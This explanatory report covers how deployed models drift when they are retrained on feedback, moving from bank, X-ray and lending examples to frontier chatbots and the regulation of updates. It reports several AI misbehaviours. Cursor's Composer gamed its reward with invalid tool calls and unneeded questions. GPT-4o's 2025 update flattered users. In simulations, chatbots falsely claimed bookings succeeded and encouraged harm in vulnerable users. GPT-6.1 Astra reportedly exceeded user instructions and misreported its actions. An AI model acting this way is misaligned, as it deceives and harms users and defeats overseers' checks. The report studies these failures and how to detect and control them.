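A reference set is a set of test cases that the developer keeps out of training and whose correct answers people established without the model's influence. The X-ray manufacturer can test every version of its model on such a set and compare the model's accuracy with how often radiologists accept its flags. If acceptance rises from 92 to 96 per cent while accuracy on the reference set falls from 90 to 86 per cent, radiologists are probably deferring to the model.

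Experts have to label the cases, and someone has to keep replacing old ones as machines and patients change. A CT scan gives a more reliable answer than an X-ray but exposes the patient to more radiation, so the manufacturer should not have hospitals order CT scans just to obtain labels. It can use patients whose doctors ordered a CT scan for other reasons, but they are likely to be sicker than average. For other patients, it can pay several radiologists to read the X-rays without seeing the flags.

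The bank can also check the model's outputs against later events. It saves each output with the version number of the model that produced it, waits for customers' complaints, and then calculates how much fraud each version missed. This method is slow, but it costs little apart from storage.

Delayed outcomes should not be the only check on a model whose errors are serious, because people can be harmed while the organisation waits for the results. Outcomes are also misleading when the model's output has changed them. For example, a correct alert can look like a false alarm if it led a doctor to save the patient.

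### How many unflagged cases to check

The bank can look for new kinds of fraud that nobody reports by having analysts review a random sample of the payments that the model did not flag. Neither a fixed test set nor customers' complaints will reveal such fraud.

In the January example, the model misses 100 frauds a day among 998,000 unflagged payments, or about one in 10,000. The bank wants to know if that figure doubles to 200. A random sample of 91,000 unflagged payments would contain about nine frauds at the normal rate and 18 after the doubling, but counts this small vary considerably by chance. If the bank sounds an alarm whenever it finds 15 or more, it will have about a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the doubling.

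Detecting a doubling of any rare error, with the same two chances, requires a sample size of roughly 9.1 divided by the normal share of missed cases. Detecting a smaller rise requires a much larger sample.

| Change to detect | Normal share of missed cases | Cases to review |
|---|---|---|
| Missed fraud doubles, from 100 to 200 a day | 1 in 10,000 | 91,000 |
| Missed fraud rises from 100 to 130 a day | 1 in 10,000 | 770,000 |
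| Missed fraud doubles among the highest-scoring unflagged payments | 1 in 400 | 3,600 |
| Missed collapsed lungs double among unflagged X-rays | 1 in 500 | 4,600 |

Analysts who review 2,000 payments a day would need more than six weeks to detect the doubling and over a year to detect the smaller rise, even if they did nothing else. The calculation also assumes that the bank already knows its normal rate and that analysts recognise every fraud they see, though in practice they would sometimes have to call the customer to check.

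The third row shows an approach that takes less work. Suppose the 20,000 unflagged payments with the highest scores contain half of the missed frauds. Sampling only those payments would reduce the work to about two days. But because the model's scores would determine which payments are checked, the bank would miss any fraud to which the model gives a very low score. The bank should therefore keep part of the sample fully random.

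Complaints are a better measure of the total amount of missed fraud than random review. If 60 per cent of victims complain within three weeks, the bank will receive about 60 complaints for each day in January and 120 for each day after missed fraud doubles. The bank can see that difference without a large random sample. Random review is worth doing mainly to find frauds that victims overlook. It requires staff to read the private transactions of people whom nobody suspects, so the bank should limit what reviewers can see and how long it keeps their notes.

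Random review is more practical for the X-ray model because missed cases are less rare. If 200 hospitals shared the work, each would need to supply only about 23 unflagged scans for a blind second reading.

### Handling some cases without the model

An organisation can learn how much people defer to a model by hiding its output in some randomly chosen cases. In the fraud example, the bank could mix random unflagged payments into the analysts' queue and hide all the scores, so that analysts would judge each payment without knowing whether the model had flagged it. If they judged far fewer flagged payments to be fraudulent when the scores were hidden, some of their usual agreement with the model would probably be deference.

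This is harder for the X-ray software, because its purpose is to move urgent scans up the list, and a scan's position reveals the flag. A hospital could move some ordinary scans up as well and hide the flags until the radiologist had recorded a finding. Mixing in more ordinary scans would make a scan's position less revealing, but patients with a collapsed lung would wait longer.

A lender that wants to learn about rejected applicants has to lend to some of them. It could approve a small random share of the applications its model would refuse, and accept the extra defaults in exchange for the information. But defaulting also harms borrowers, leaving them with debt and a damaged credit record. The lender should therefore keep these loans small and choose applicants close to the cut-off who appear able to afford the repayments.

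The limit is stricter in medicine, because withholding alerts from a random group of patients is very hard to justify once there is good evidence that the alerts save lives. Adam and colleagues recommend that, for a fraction of patients, doctors record their opinion before seeing the alert. These patients give up much less, because their doctors still see the alert. The recorded opinion provides a label that the alert could not have influenced, though it does not show what would have happened without the alert.

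### Comparing with a frozen version

A bank can also keep an old version of its fraud model running in the background, scoring the same payments without affecting decisions. Reviewers then examine the payments on which the old and new versions disagree, so they do not have to search through hundreds of thousands of cases that both versions treat alike.

The frozen version should come from before the suspect feedback entered training. OSFI already expects institutions to keep a retired model for a set period as a benchmark or fallback. Running it takes computing time, and the results need interpretation. The new version may disagree with the old one because it has learned about a new fraud or because it has learned the analysts' mistakes, so someone who cannot see either score has to decide which version is right. The comparison also cannot reveal fraud that both versions miss. The method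 adds little risk for customers, but if a reviewer discovers that the bank wrongly blocked someone's card, the bank should correct the error, not just use the case as data.

One answer from each version of a language model is not enough to detect drift, because the same version can answer differently each time. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (Garcia-Lorite and Merino, 2026) proposes running the same prompt many times in fresh sessions, grouping answers that mean the same thing, and comparing each group's share of the answers with a baseline. One of its measures, total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares. The paper illustrates the method with two tasks, classifying borrowers and recommending music albums.

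Suppose a model that assesses loan applications runs 100 times on one application and recommends approval in 70 runs, referral to a person in 20 and refusal in 10. In 100 runs of a later version, the counts are 80, 15 and 5. The distance between the two sets of answers is half the sum of the changes in the three shares, or (0.10 + 0.05 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.10. The bank needs only the model's answers to calculate this, so it can use the method on a model that an outside supplier updates.

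Garcia-Lorite and Merino explain that the distance does not show whether a change is good or bad, and that rare answers may never appear in the sample. An answer with a 1 per cent chance of appearing in each run would be absent from all 100 runs about 37 per cent of the time. Running enough prompts often enough can also become expensive.

### Stopping the learning and repairing the damage

An alarm is useful only if the organisation has decided in advance what will happen when it sounds. If each monthly check has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 46 per cent. If every alarm meant withdrawing the model, staff would soon want to raise the threshold.

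A lower threshold makes sense for pausing the learning than for replacing the model, because the current version stays in service during a pause and a false alarm does little more than delay an update. The bank could pause the nightly retraining as soon as a random sample contained 15 missed frauds, and restore an older version only if a second source confirmed the decline. But fraud changes quickly, so even a pause needs a deadline for finding the cause.

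The software should pause retraining automatically, because nobody reviews the new version before morning. Someone outside the development team should decide when retraining can resume. OSFI asks for escalation procedures, which would support this arrangement, but it does not say who must have the authority to stop an update.

Rollback is a stronger control. OpenAI used it in April 2025 when it withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter its users. When a model changes every night, choosing which version to restore is difficult. If the analysts became careless three weeks ago, about twenty versions have learned from their mistakes, and yesterday's version is nearly as bad as today's. The bank should test several earlier versions on its reference set and on recent confirmed fraud, because a version from before the problem may also predate a new method of fraud.

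Restoring an old model does not correct the labels, so if the bank retrains it on the same records, it will learn the same errors again. The bank has to set the suspect labels aside first, which it can do only if it has recorded who made each label, when, and whether that person had seen the model's output.

The X-ray manufacturer has to coordinate a rollback with its hospitals. Radiologists need to know that the software's behaviour has changed again, and hospitals need instructions that match the restored version. The FDA draft notes that some corrective actions do not need a new submission, but manufacturers must still report certain adverse events and corrections.

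Decisions made by the faulty version may still be affecting people. Over three weeks, the fraud model scores about 21 million payments. The bank can rescore them with a sound version and send analysts only the payments for which the decision would change. If the decision changed for one payment in 10,000, analysts would have about 2,100 to review, roughly a day's work. The bank could then unblock cards, refund fees and contact customers who may not have noticed a fraud.

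Some medical errors cannot be repaired this way. By the time a manufacturer discovers that its software missed collapsed lungs last month, most of those patients will have been treated or harmed. Rechecking the scans is still worthwhile, because a radiologist may have missed the collapse too and the patient may need follow-up. The manufacturer usually cannot contact patients itself, so it has to tell each hospital which scans to check.

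The faulty decisions may also have entered the training data of other models. If a wrongly frozen account caused a missed loan payment, the bank has to refund the late fee and also correct the payment record before using that record to train its credit model.

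## How frontier systems learn from users and operators

Customers eventually report much of the fraud that a bank's model misses, but most of a chatbot's answers get no such follow-up. A user who gets a wrong answer about whether two medicines are safe to take together might never find out, and the developer almost certainly won't. Developers of frontier systems therefore rely heavily on people's immediate reactions, which they convert into scores that the model is trained to increase.

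### From a click to a reward

In the usual method, a person sees two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. The developer uses many thousands of these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to score any reply. The chatbot is then trained by reinforcement learning, in which it writes replies, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the chatbot's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. A penalty keeps the chatbot close to an earlier reference version. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, explains that a game's programmer can reward winning, whereas the qualities people want from a language model are hard to write as a formula.

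Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how Meta trained its social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Their reward model uses a standard formula for the chance that a person prefers reply A to reply B, given the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

With equal scores, the chance is 50 per cent. A lead of one point raises it to 73 per cent and a lead of two points to 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted chances fit people's actual choices as closely as possible.

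Ratings need a different approach because the user sees only one reply. The developer can train a model to predict the chance that a reply will get a thumbs-up, then use that predicted chance as the reward. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, did this with the heart emoji that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a reply. Only about one reply in 1,000 received a heart, so they built a set of a million examples in which one in ten had a heart. Every reply without a heart counted as a negative example, whether the user was satisfied or annoyed.

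Developers can also train a model to predict user behaviour. Nie and colleagues trained one to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes. When someone edits a reply, the chatbot can learn to imitate the new version directly, without a prediction model. Meta paid annotators to rewrite poor replies for this kind of training.

In coding tools, the developer can also measure how much of the suggested code people accept and keep. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that new models for its Copilot coding assistant raised the acceptance rate by 12 per cent and the number of accepted and retained characters by 20 per cent. Retention is the better measure of usefulness, because a programmer may accept ten lines and then delete eight of them.

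Task outcomes don't depend on anyone's opinion. If a model writes a program, the developer can test the program and reward the model if the tests pass. This is the closest thing in frontier training to a reference standard, but it works only for tasks with checkable answers, and a program can pass every test and still have a security flaw.

### How operators' signals differ

An operator, a business that builds a service on another company's model, can often see what happened after a conversation. An airline knows whether a passenger got her refund, and a software company knows whether the code the model suggested is still in its product a month later. Such records can be far more informative than a user's thumbs-up.

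But the operator also decides what counts as success. If the airline treats a complaint as resolved when the passenger does not write again within a week, a passenger who gives up on a valid claim counts as a success. A model trained on the airline's records could learn to discourage claims, and might do so to some extent in other companies' services too. An operator can apply the same bad definition to a million conversations, so the errors do not cancel out the way errors from users' varying tastes and moods can.

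Developers have published much more about users' signals than about operators'. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which explains how the company updates ChatGPT, mentions users' ratings, their choices between replies and their patterns of use, but no signals from businesses that build on its models. (Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.) GitHub and Cursor, which makes a code editor, provide the closest public evidence on operators' signals. But both train models for their own products, so neither shows what happens when a model shared by many businesses is trained on one operator's definition of success.

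### Updates every month and every five hours

OpenAI, Nie and colleagues, GitHub, and *Improving Composer through real-time RL* describe how often four systems change. One check in the table is an A/B test, in which a company gives the new version to randomly chosen users and compares their behaviour with that of users who still have the old one.

| System | Pace of updates | Checks on a new version |
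|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | Five major updates in the year to May 2025 | Offline tests, safety tests, trials by expert staff, small A/B test |
| Meta's social chatbots | Eight public versions from August 2024 to April 2025 | Offline tests, human comparisons, safety review, A/B test |
| Copilot's suggestions for the next edit | Dozens of candidates a month | Offline tests, use by GitHub's own staff, A/B test |
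| Cursor's Composer | Up to one version every five hours | Automated tests for significant regressions |

The first three systems use periodic retraining in batches. Composer, Cursor's coding model, is much closer to continual learning. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) from people's use of the current version. It converts their reactions into rewards, adjusts the weights, runs its tests and releases the new version if the results are good. Cursor first used this method for Tab, its model for completing code as people type. A programmer who uses Composer all day may work with two or three versions, whereas Goemans and colleagues described current language models as largely static.

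Jackson and colleagues do not say whether a person approves each version. With up to five releases a day, the automatic tests probably provide most of the protection, as they do for the bank's fraud model.

One reason Cursor updates so quickly is that feedback is most useful for training when it concerns replies from the version being trained. Such feedback covers the mistakes that version actually makes. Jackson and colleagues warn that older data would increase the chance of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. Meta also found an advantage in newer data. When it trained two chatbots from the same starting point, the one that used prompts from the latest version's conversations gained 10.6 per cent more on Meta's measure of how deeply users engaged.

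This preference for fresh data makes feedback drift harder to control because the model has influenced the newest conversations most, as with the bank's most recent fraud labels.

Reward models go out of date as well. Meta's reward model from September 2024 matched annotators' choices in 72.5 per cent of the comparisons in its latest batch, but in only 57.2 per cent of those collected the next month. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Meta therefore kept retraining the reward model as well as the chatbot. A reviewer who wants to know why a chatbot has changed may have to examine both models.

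### Reward gaming in Composer

Live training improved Composer on Cursor's own measures. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 per cent more often, and users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The model also responded 10.3 per cent faster.

Cursor also found two cases of reward gaming, in which a model raises its reward without doing the job better. Composer writes instructions in a fixed format to use tools, such as those that read files or run commands. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid instructions. Composer learned to write invalid instructions on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not lower its reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid instructions as failures.

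In the second case, Composer learned to ask questions when it should have edited the code. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it had not written. Suppose a good edit earns +1, a bad edit −1 and a question 0. If the model has a 40 per cent chance of getting an edit right, editing earns 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on average, so asking a question earns more even when the request is clear. The share of replies with edits would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not noticed the trend and changed the reward.

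Both faults came from cases that the reward left out. The lender's model has the same weakness when it learns nothing from rejected applicants, but Composer could also increase the number of missing cases itself. Cursor caught the second fault by tracking how often the model edited code, a count that did not depend on users' approval. A developer should keep several such counts, including refusals, questions and unfinished tasks, because a model can improve its average score by avoiding difficult work.

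Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes gaming riskier but also harder to hide, because real users want their work done and will object when it isn't. They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must improve the model. That is true by definition, so the argument depends on whether the reward does capture what users want. It is fairly persuasive for code that crashes at once, but weaker for a flaw that someone discovers three weeks later, since Composer generally gets its feedback within an hour and could go through about 100 more versions before then.

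Cursor is also adapting the method to longer tasks, where users give feedback less often but judge a complete result. It is exploring versions for particular organisations. If a company's programmers always accept code that has no tests, its version could learn to write fewer tests.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the update, reports that about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. The new version flattered users. OpenAI's later, fuller account adds that the new version also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

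The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the ratings had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. It had also seen memory of earlier conversations worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

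Ratings were one of several suspected causes. OpenAI's two accounts do not give the weights of the reward signals or the results of removing one change at a time, so outsiders cannot tell how much each change contributed. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, was surprised that this seemed to be the first time OpenAI had used the ratings in this way. But OpenAI said in its first account that it already taught its models with such ratings, so the separate reward signal may have been the only new element.

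Before release, OpenAI's offline tests, including those on behaviour, generally looked good. In the A/B test, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The testers did not explicitly identify sycophancy in their hands-on testing, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

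OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It had discussed the risk for some time, its published rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of this work was part of the release process. The metrics for the update were favourable and testers were uneasy. OpenAI released it, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". Willison considers trusting the metrics over the testers to be OpenAI's biggest mistake.

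The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed because OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn good ratings, then looked at users' ratings, their preferences between replies and their patterns of use. Either a more useful model or a more flattering one would have scored well.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, which reduced much of the harm without changing the model's weights. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted roughly five days. OpenAI could act quickly because it had only one bad update to undo and still had the previous version.

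OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, hallucination, unreliability and flaws in personality as reasons to block a release, even when it could not measure them precisely and A/B test results looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It said it would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

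OpenAI's promise to block releases matters most, since the testers' doubts had not been enough to stop this release. The company did not specify who would decide if testers and product managers disagreed. In its first account, it also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help with replies that users like at first but soon regret relying on, but it will not help much with a user who enjoys being flattered for months.

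### How the mix of rewards can flip a preference

An invented example shows how adding ratings can change what a chatbot learns. Return to the user who asks about two medicines. A candid reply warns her not to combine them, while an agreeable one tells her not to worry. The developer's primary signal prefers the candid reply by 0.4, and the ratings signal prefers the agreeable one by 0.6. If ratings carry a share w of the total weight, the candid reply's lead is

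0.4 × (1 − w) − 0.6 × w = 0.4 − w

| Weight on ratings | Lead of the candid reply |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.40 |
| 20% | 0.20 |
| 30% | 0.10 |
| 40% | 0 |
| 50% | −0.10 |

The preference reverses once ratings carry more than 40 per cent of the weight. The chatbot's behaviour can change more abruptly than these figures suggest, because training makes the higher-scoring reply more frequent. Suppose the reference version gives each reply half the time. Under a common form of the penalty for moving away from that version, full training multiplies the odds of the candid reply by e^(lead/β), where lead is the candid reply's lead in score and β is the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, the chatbot gives the candid reply 73 per cent of the time when ratings have 30 per cent of the weight, but only 27 per cent of the time when they have 50 per cent.

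Two changes that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. Suppose the developer gives ratings 25 per cent of the weight, and the candid reply still leads by 0.15. In a separate trial without ratings, the developer makes another change that reduces the candid reply's lead on the primary signal from 0.4 to 0.15. Both changes pass because the candid reply still leads in each trial. When the developer combines them, the lead becomes 0.15 × 0.75 − 0.6 × 0.25, or about −0.04, and the agreeable reply wins. OpenAI's practice was to test many small adjustments independently, combine them and then evaluate the result. That final evaluation has to detect sycophancy, because the separate tests may not.

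The tipping point also varies between subjects. If the primary signal scores candour only 0.1 higher than agreement on some question, and ratings still score agreement 0.6 higher, the combined score favours agreement once ratings exceed about 14 per cent of the total weight. A developer that chose a weight of 20 per cent after testing questions about medicines could still end up with a chatbot that is sycophantic about relationships or business plans, where the primary signal may be weaker. The right weight for one developer is also a poor guide for another, because their reward models may use different scales.

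### Experiments on training for approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, simulated this kind of training with small open models that already had safety training, mainly one with 8 billion parameters. Other language models played the users and rated the replies. In each round, the researchers trained the chatbot on well-rated and badly rated conversations, then collected new conversations with the updated version.

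Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the chatbot had to book a ticket, but its booking tool always failed. Simulated users disliked hearing about the failure and could not see what the tool had done, so the chatbot learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In a therapy-like setting, it learned to encourage drug use or violence in users who wanted approval for them.

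The researchers then made only some of the simulated users in the therapy setting easy to manipulate. Even when these users were 2 per cent of the total, the chatbot learned to recognise them from details in their background and encouraged harmful behaviour mainly in them, while treating nearly everyone else appropriately. A model has less opportunity to target paid annotators this way, because it usually has no information about the person who will judge its reply. A user's conversation, however, can reveal that she is lonely, trusting or dependent on the chatbot.

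An average score can hide such behaviour, just as the fraud model's overall miss rate hid its decline for customers over 70. A test whose questions contain no signs of vulnerability will not detect it. When Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity on the version trained with 2 per cent vulnerable users, its scores did not differ from those of the original model.

The researchers tried two remedies, with limited success. They mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75 per cent of it in some runs. This did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting but improved scores on the standard tests, so a developer relying on those tests might have thought the problem was solved. They also had another language model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying and instead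 began to talk users out of travelling.

These experiments show that the mechanism is possible, but not how common it is. The researchers wrote the instructions for the simulated users and chose settings where they expected trouble. They did not test real users, who may penalize bad advice more reliably, and today's frontier models are much more capable than the ones they trained. They argue that the results matter even if only a small minority of real people rate replies as the simulated users did. Some users may also rate replies dishonestly to corrupt a model, so developers need to screen feedback before training on it.

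Han and colleagues trained three versions of a Meta chatbot. In training, all three had the same weights on helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3), but each had a different weight on a model that predicted heart reactions. Each version then answered at least a million prompts in a live test with real users.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
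|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart at the end of a friendly conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The version trained with the most weight on hearts began to say goodbye for no reason, sometimes in every reply. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

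Hearts are so rare that the 28 per cent gain is an increase from about 1,000 to 1,280 per million replies. At the rates in the table, a million replies would also contain about 21,000 more goodbyes. The decline in helpfulness comes from a reward model's scores rather than users' judgements, so its practical size is uncertain, but it grew as the weight on hearts increased. Safety scores also fell in both versions.

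The model that predicted hearts had other faults that matter for the medicines example. It was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because users rarely send hearts after a refusal. Han and colleagues still found it useful for forecasting, because its average scores correlated at 0.95 with the actual rate of hearts across ten earlier versions of the chatbot. A developer can therefore predict very accurately how much people will like a new version without learning whether its answers are true.

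Nie and colleagues were more cautious about ratings. Meta wanted its social chatbots to increase engagement, and seven of the eight public versions did so in week-long tests. The exception was the twelfth version overall. Meta's reward model for user conversations scored its replies above those of the previous version 70.7 per cent of the time, compared with the usual 50 to 65 per cent, yet the depth of real engagement fell by 2.9 per cent. A second reward model, trained on internal conversations, scored the new version higher only 43.7 per cent of the time.

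The chatbot had learned to score well on one reward model in ways that people did not like. Meta now treats an unusually high score as a warning and tries to keep it below 65 per cent. This is a sensible rule for any developer that trains on feedback, but it only helps keep training directed at the target the developer has chosen. Meta's target was engagement, which a chatbot can increase without benefiting users.

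Meta also decided not to use its models of users' ratings directly as rewards in reinforcement learning. Nie and colleagues found that users tended to skip a clarifying question and give the thumbs-up to the final answer, so a model trained on their ratings scored long answers above useful questions. Users also rated replies at the end of conversations, when flattery is common. And the rating models' scores depended partly on the mood of earlier messages instead of the latest reply. Meta instead uses ratings in a smaller role, to help rank several candidate replies before the best one becomes a training example.

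In another of Meta's experiments, the chatbot's earlier replies affected its training even after the company had corrected the reward. Engineers removed all emojis from the text given to the reward model, so they could not raise a reply's score. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chatbot copied the style of earlier messages in the conversations it trained on. Developers may therefore have to clean the training conversations as well as correct the reward.

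*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, explains that reward models can learn to give higher scores to replies that mirror a person's views, and that reinforcement learning then increases this tendency. Better annotators or more comparisons will not remove this sycophancy by themselves. The survey distinguishes stock phrases of agreement from a subtler form, in which a model argues for the user's belief and leaves out the evidence against it. A developer could find the phrases with a simple text search, but testing for the subtler form requires someone who knows what evidence is missing.

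Some newer work tries to make gaming easier to see. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) replaces a single predicted reaction with predictions of several behaviours over different periods, so the developer can reward some behaviours and penalise others. Meta, for example, could have rewarded hearts while penalising conversations that ended too soon. Someone still has to know which behaviours are bad signs, and people recognised "bye" as one only after reading the replies.

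### What has changed since 2025

In May 2025, OpenAI said it had used its tests for deception more to track progress than to block a launch. It has since made behaviour a stronger condition for release. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as intended, that can block even internal use of a model.

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns that researchers had raised during internal tests, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). The model was due in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding product. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) reports that the tests found the model could act beyond a user's instructions and then give an inaccurate account of what it had done. OpenAI confirmed the decision and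 said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026).

None of these reports cites training on user feedback as a cause, so the case differs from GPT-4o's, but it is evidence that OpenAI's internal reviewers can now stop a major product shortly before its planned release, which the testers of April 2025 could not do. Blocking GPT-6.1 Astra must also have been expensive, which makes the 2025 promise more credible. But OpenAI chose the tests, set the standard and made the decision itself. Its reviewers also had far more time than they would with a system like Composer, because they were reviewing a new model with a planned launch date, while Composer's next version is never more than a few hours away.

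## Which bank and device controls carry over to frontier systems

OpenAI judged GPT-6.1 Astra by a standard it had written. Governments have begun to require frontier developers to publish such standards and to report on new models, but no rule described below requires a regulator's permission before a developer releases an update.

### What developers must do when they update a model

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report gives basic facts such as the release date, languages and intended uses. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk.

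California does not define "substantially modified". Like OSFI, it leaves the company to decide what counts, but it requires large developers to explain in a published framework how they decide. Anthropic had proposed a similar trigger for updating system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's tests and risks.

The law adds up computing power across updates. Suppose a developer trains a model with 0.9 × 10^26 operations and then retrains it repeatedly on user feedback, using 0.02 × 10^26 each time. The sixth round takes the total above the threshold, and the model becomes a frontier model. But California does not tell developers to add up changes in behaviour. A developer that judges each update separately could make a hundred small updates to a model already above the threshold without a new report.

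It is also unclear when deployment begins, because giving outsiders a model mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment. If a chatbot has 500 million weekly users, its developer might try a new version on 1 per cent of them, or five million people, and call that an evaluation.

SB 53 would not require a report on a flattering chatbot to mention flattery. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. This definition excludes bad advice that harms people one at a time, in separate conversations.

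New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has the same trigger. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes its transparency report as mirroring California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* lists the same duty to explain how the developer identifies substantial modifications. However, New York has created an office that can adopt rules implementing the law, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. The office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers, so officials who know how banks define a material change could end up defining it for frontier models.

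By contrast, the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat further training by the same provider as part of the original model's life cycle, so an update doesn't create a new model. The provider does have to keep its documentation current. Another company that modifies the model becomes a provider only if it uses more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, that threshold is about 10^26 operations, far more than training from feedback would normally use.

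The EU's voluntary Code of Practice adds promises about risk reports for the most capable models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company intends to keep them. OpenAI will update a model's report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its basis for accepting the model's risks. One example is further post-training, which includes learning from feedback, if it materially changes the model's capabilities. Every six months, OpenAI will also consider whether its most capable models need an updated report. It may run lighter tests when it releases an updated model.

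OpenAI uses the same document as its framework under SB 53, but the document contains no separate test of when a model is substantially modified. It covers four risk categories, which are cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Manipulation is the closest to the harms that training on user ratings can cause, though OpenAI's examples are influence operations and election interference. It also has the least developed release tests of the four. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and thinks developers may handle this risk better by monitoring after release than by testing before it.

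A feedback-driven update would probably qualify under these rules if it made a model much better at hacking, but probably not if it made the model more flattering, unless the developer had chosen a criterion that included behaviour.

### Whether the bank framework fits generative AI

US bank supervisors excluded generative and agentic AI from SR 26-2, which is an argument against borrowing their controls for frontier systems. If their framework doesn't fit a bank's chatbot, it is hard to see why it would fit the developer of the underlying model.

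American Banker's opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* says that the 2011 guidance was built for deterministic statistical models and that applying it rigidly to language models was slowing careful deployment. The old guidance fits agents even less well. It gave each model an owner and an independent validator, but when several agents share a task, one agent's output becomes another's input and errors can spread between them.

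The same article warns that removing a framework without replacing it is risky. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, accepts that fast progress makes definitive guidance impractical but says banks must still face the risks. Harker (2026), who led the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia until 2025, is more confident in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* and thinks examiners already have some of the tools they need.

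The OCC (2026) partly agreed when it issued its framework for examiners less than seven months after the exclusion. One component is called "Model Risk Management Extensions", and the OCC intends the whole framework to supplement existing practice. This counters the claim that nothing in bank supervision fits generative AI. It is weaker evidence that the controls work, because the framework is optional for banks and too new to have a record. The exclusion is still a reason not to copy the bank framework whole, particularly its statistical tests of numerical estimates. But a reviewer of either a credit-scoring model or a text generator can ask what changed, who might be harmed and who can stop a release.

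### A published change plan with limits on results

A change plan works if the developer knows roughly how it will retrain its model and can measure the behaviours that matter. Reviewers can then examine the method once and check the results of each update. Frontier developers usually meet the first condition. For example, Cursor repeats the same training cycle every few hours, and Meta refined one procedure over eight public versions.

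OpenAI has moved partway towards such plans. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. That would presumably include runs that reward the model for good ratings. OpenAI says it is still building towards full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments that aviation and nuclear power rely on.

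The following invented plan is for the chatbot that answers the question about two medicines.

| Part of the plan | Draft rule |
|---|---|
| Permitted changes | Retrain on new ratings of the same kind. Keep ratings at or below 20 per cent of the total reward. |
| Excluded changes | New kinds of reward, including return visits. |
| Limits on results | Correct at least 95 per cent of users who state a dangerous belief about medicines. Give conflicting answers on no more than 5 per cent of 2,000 question pairs that differ only in the user's opinion. |
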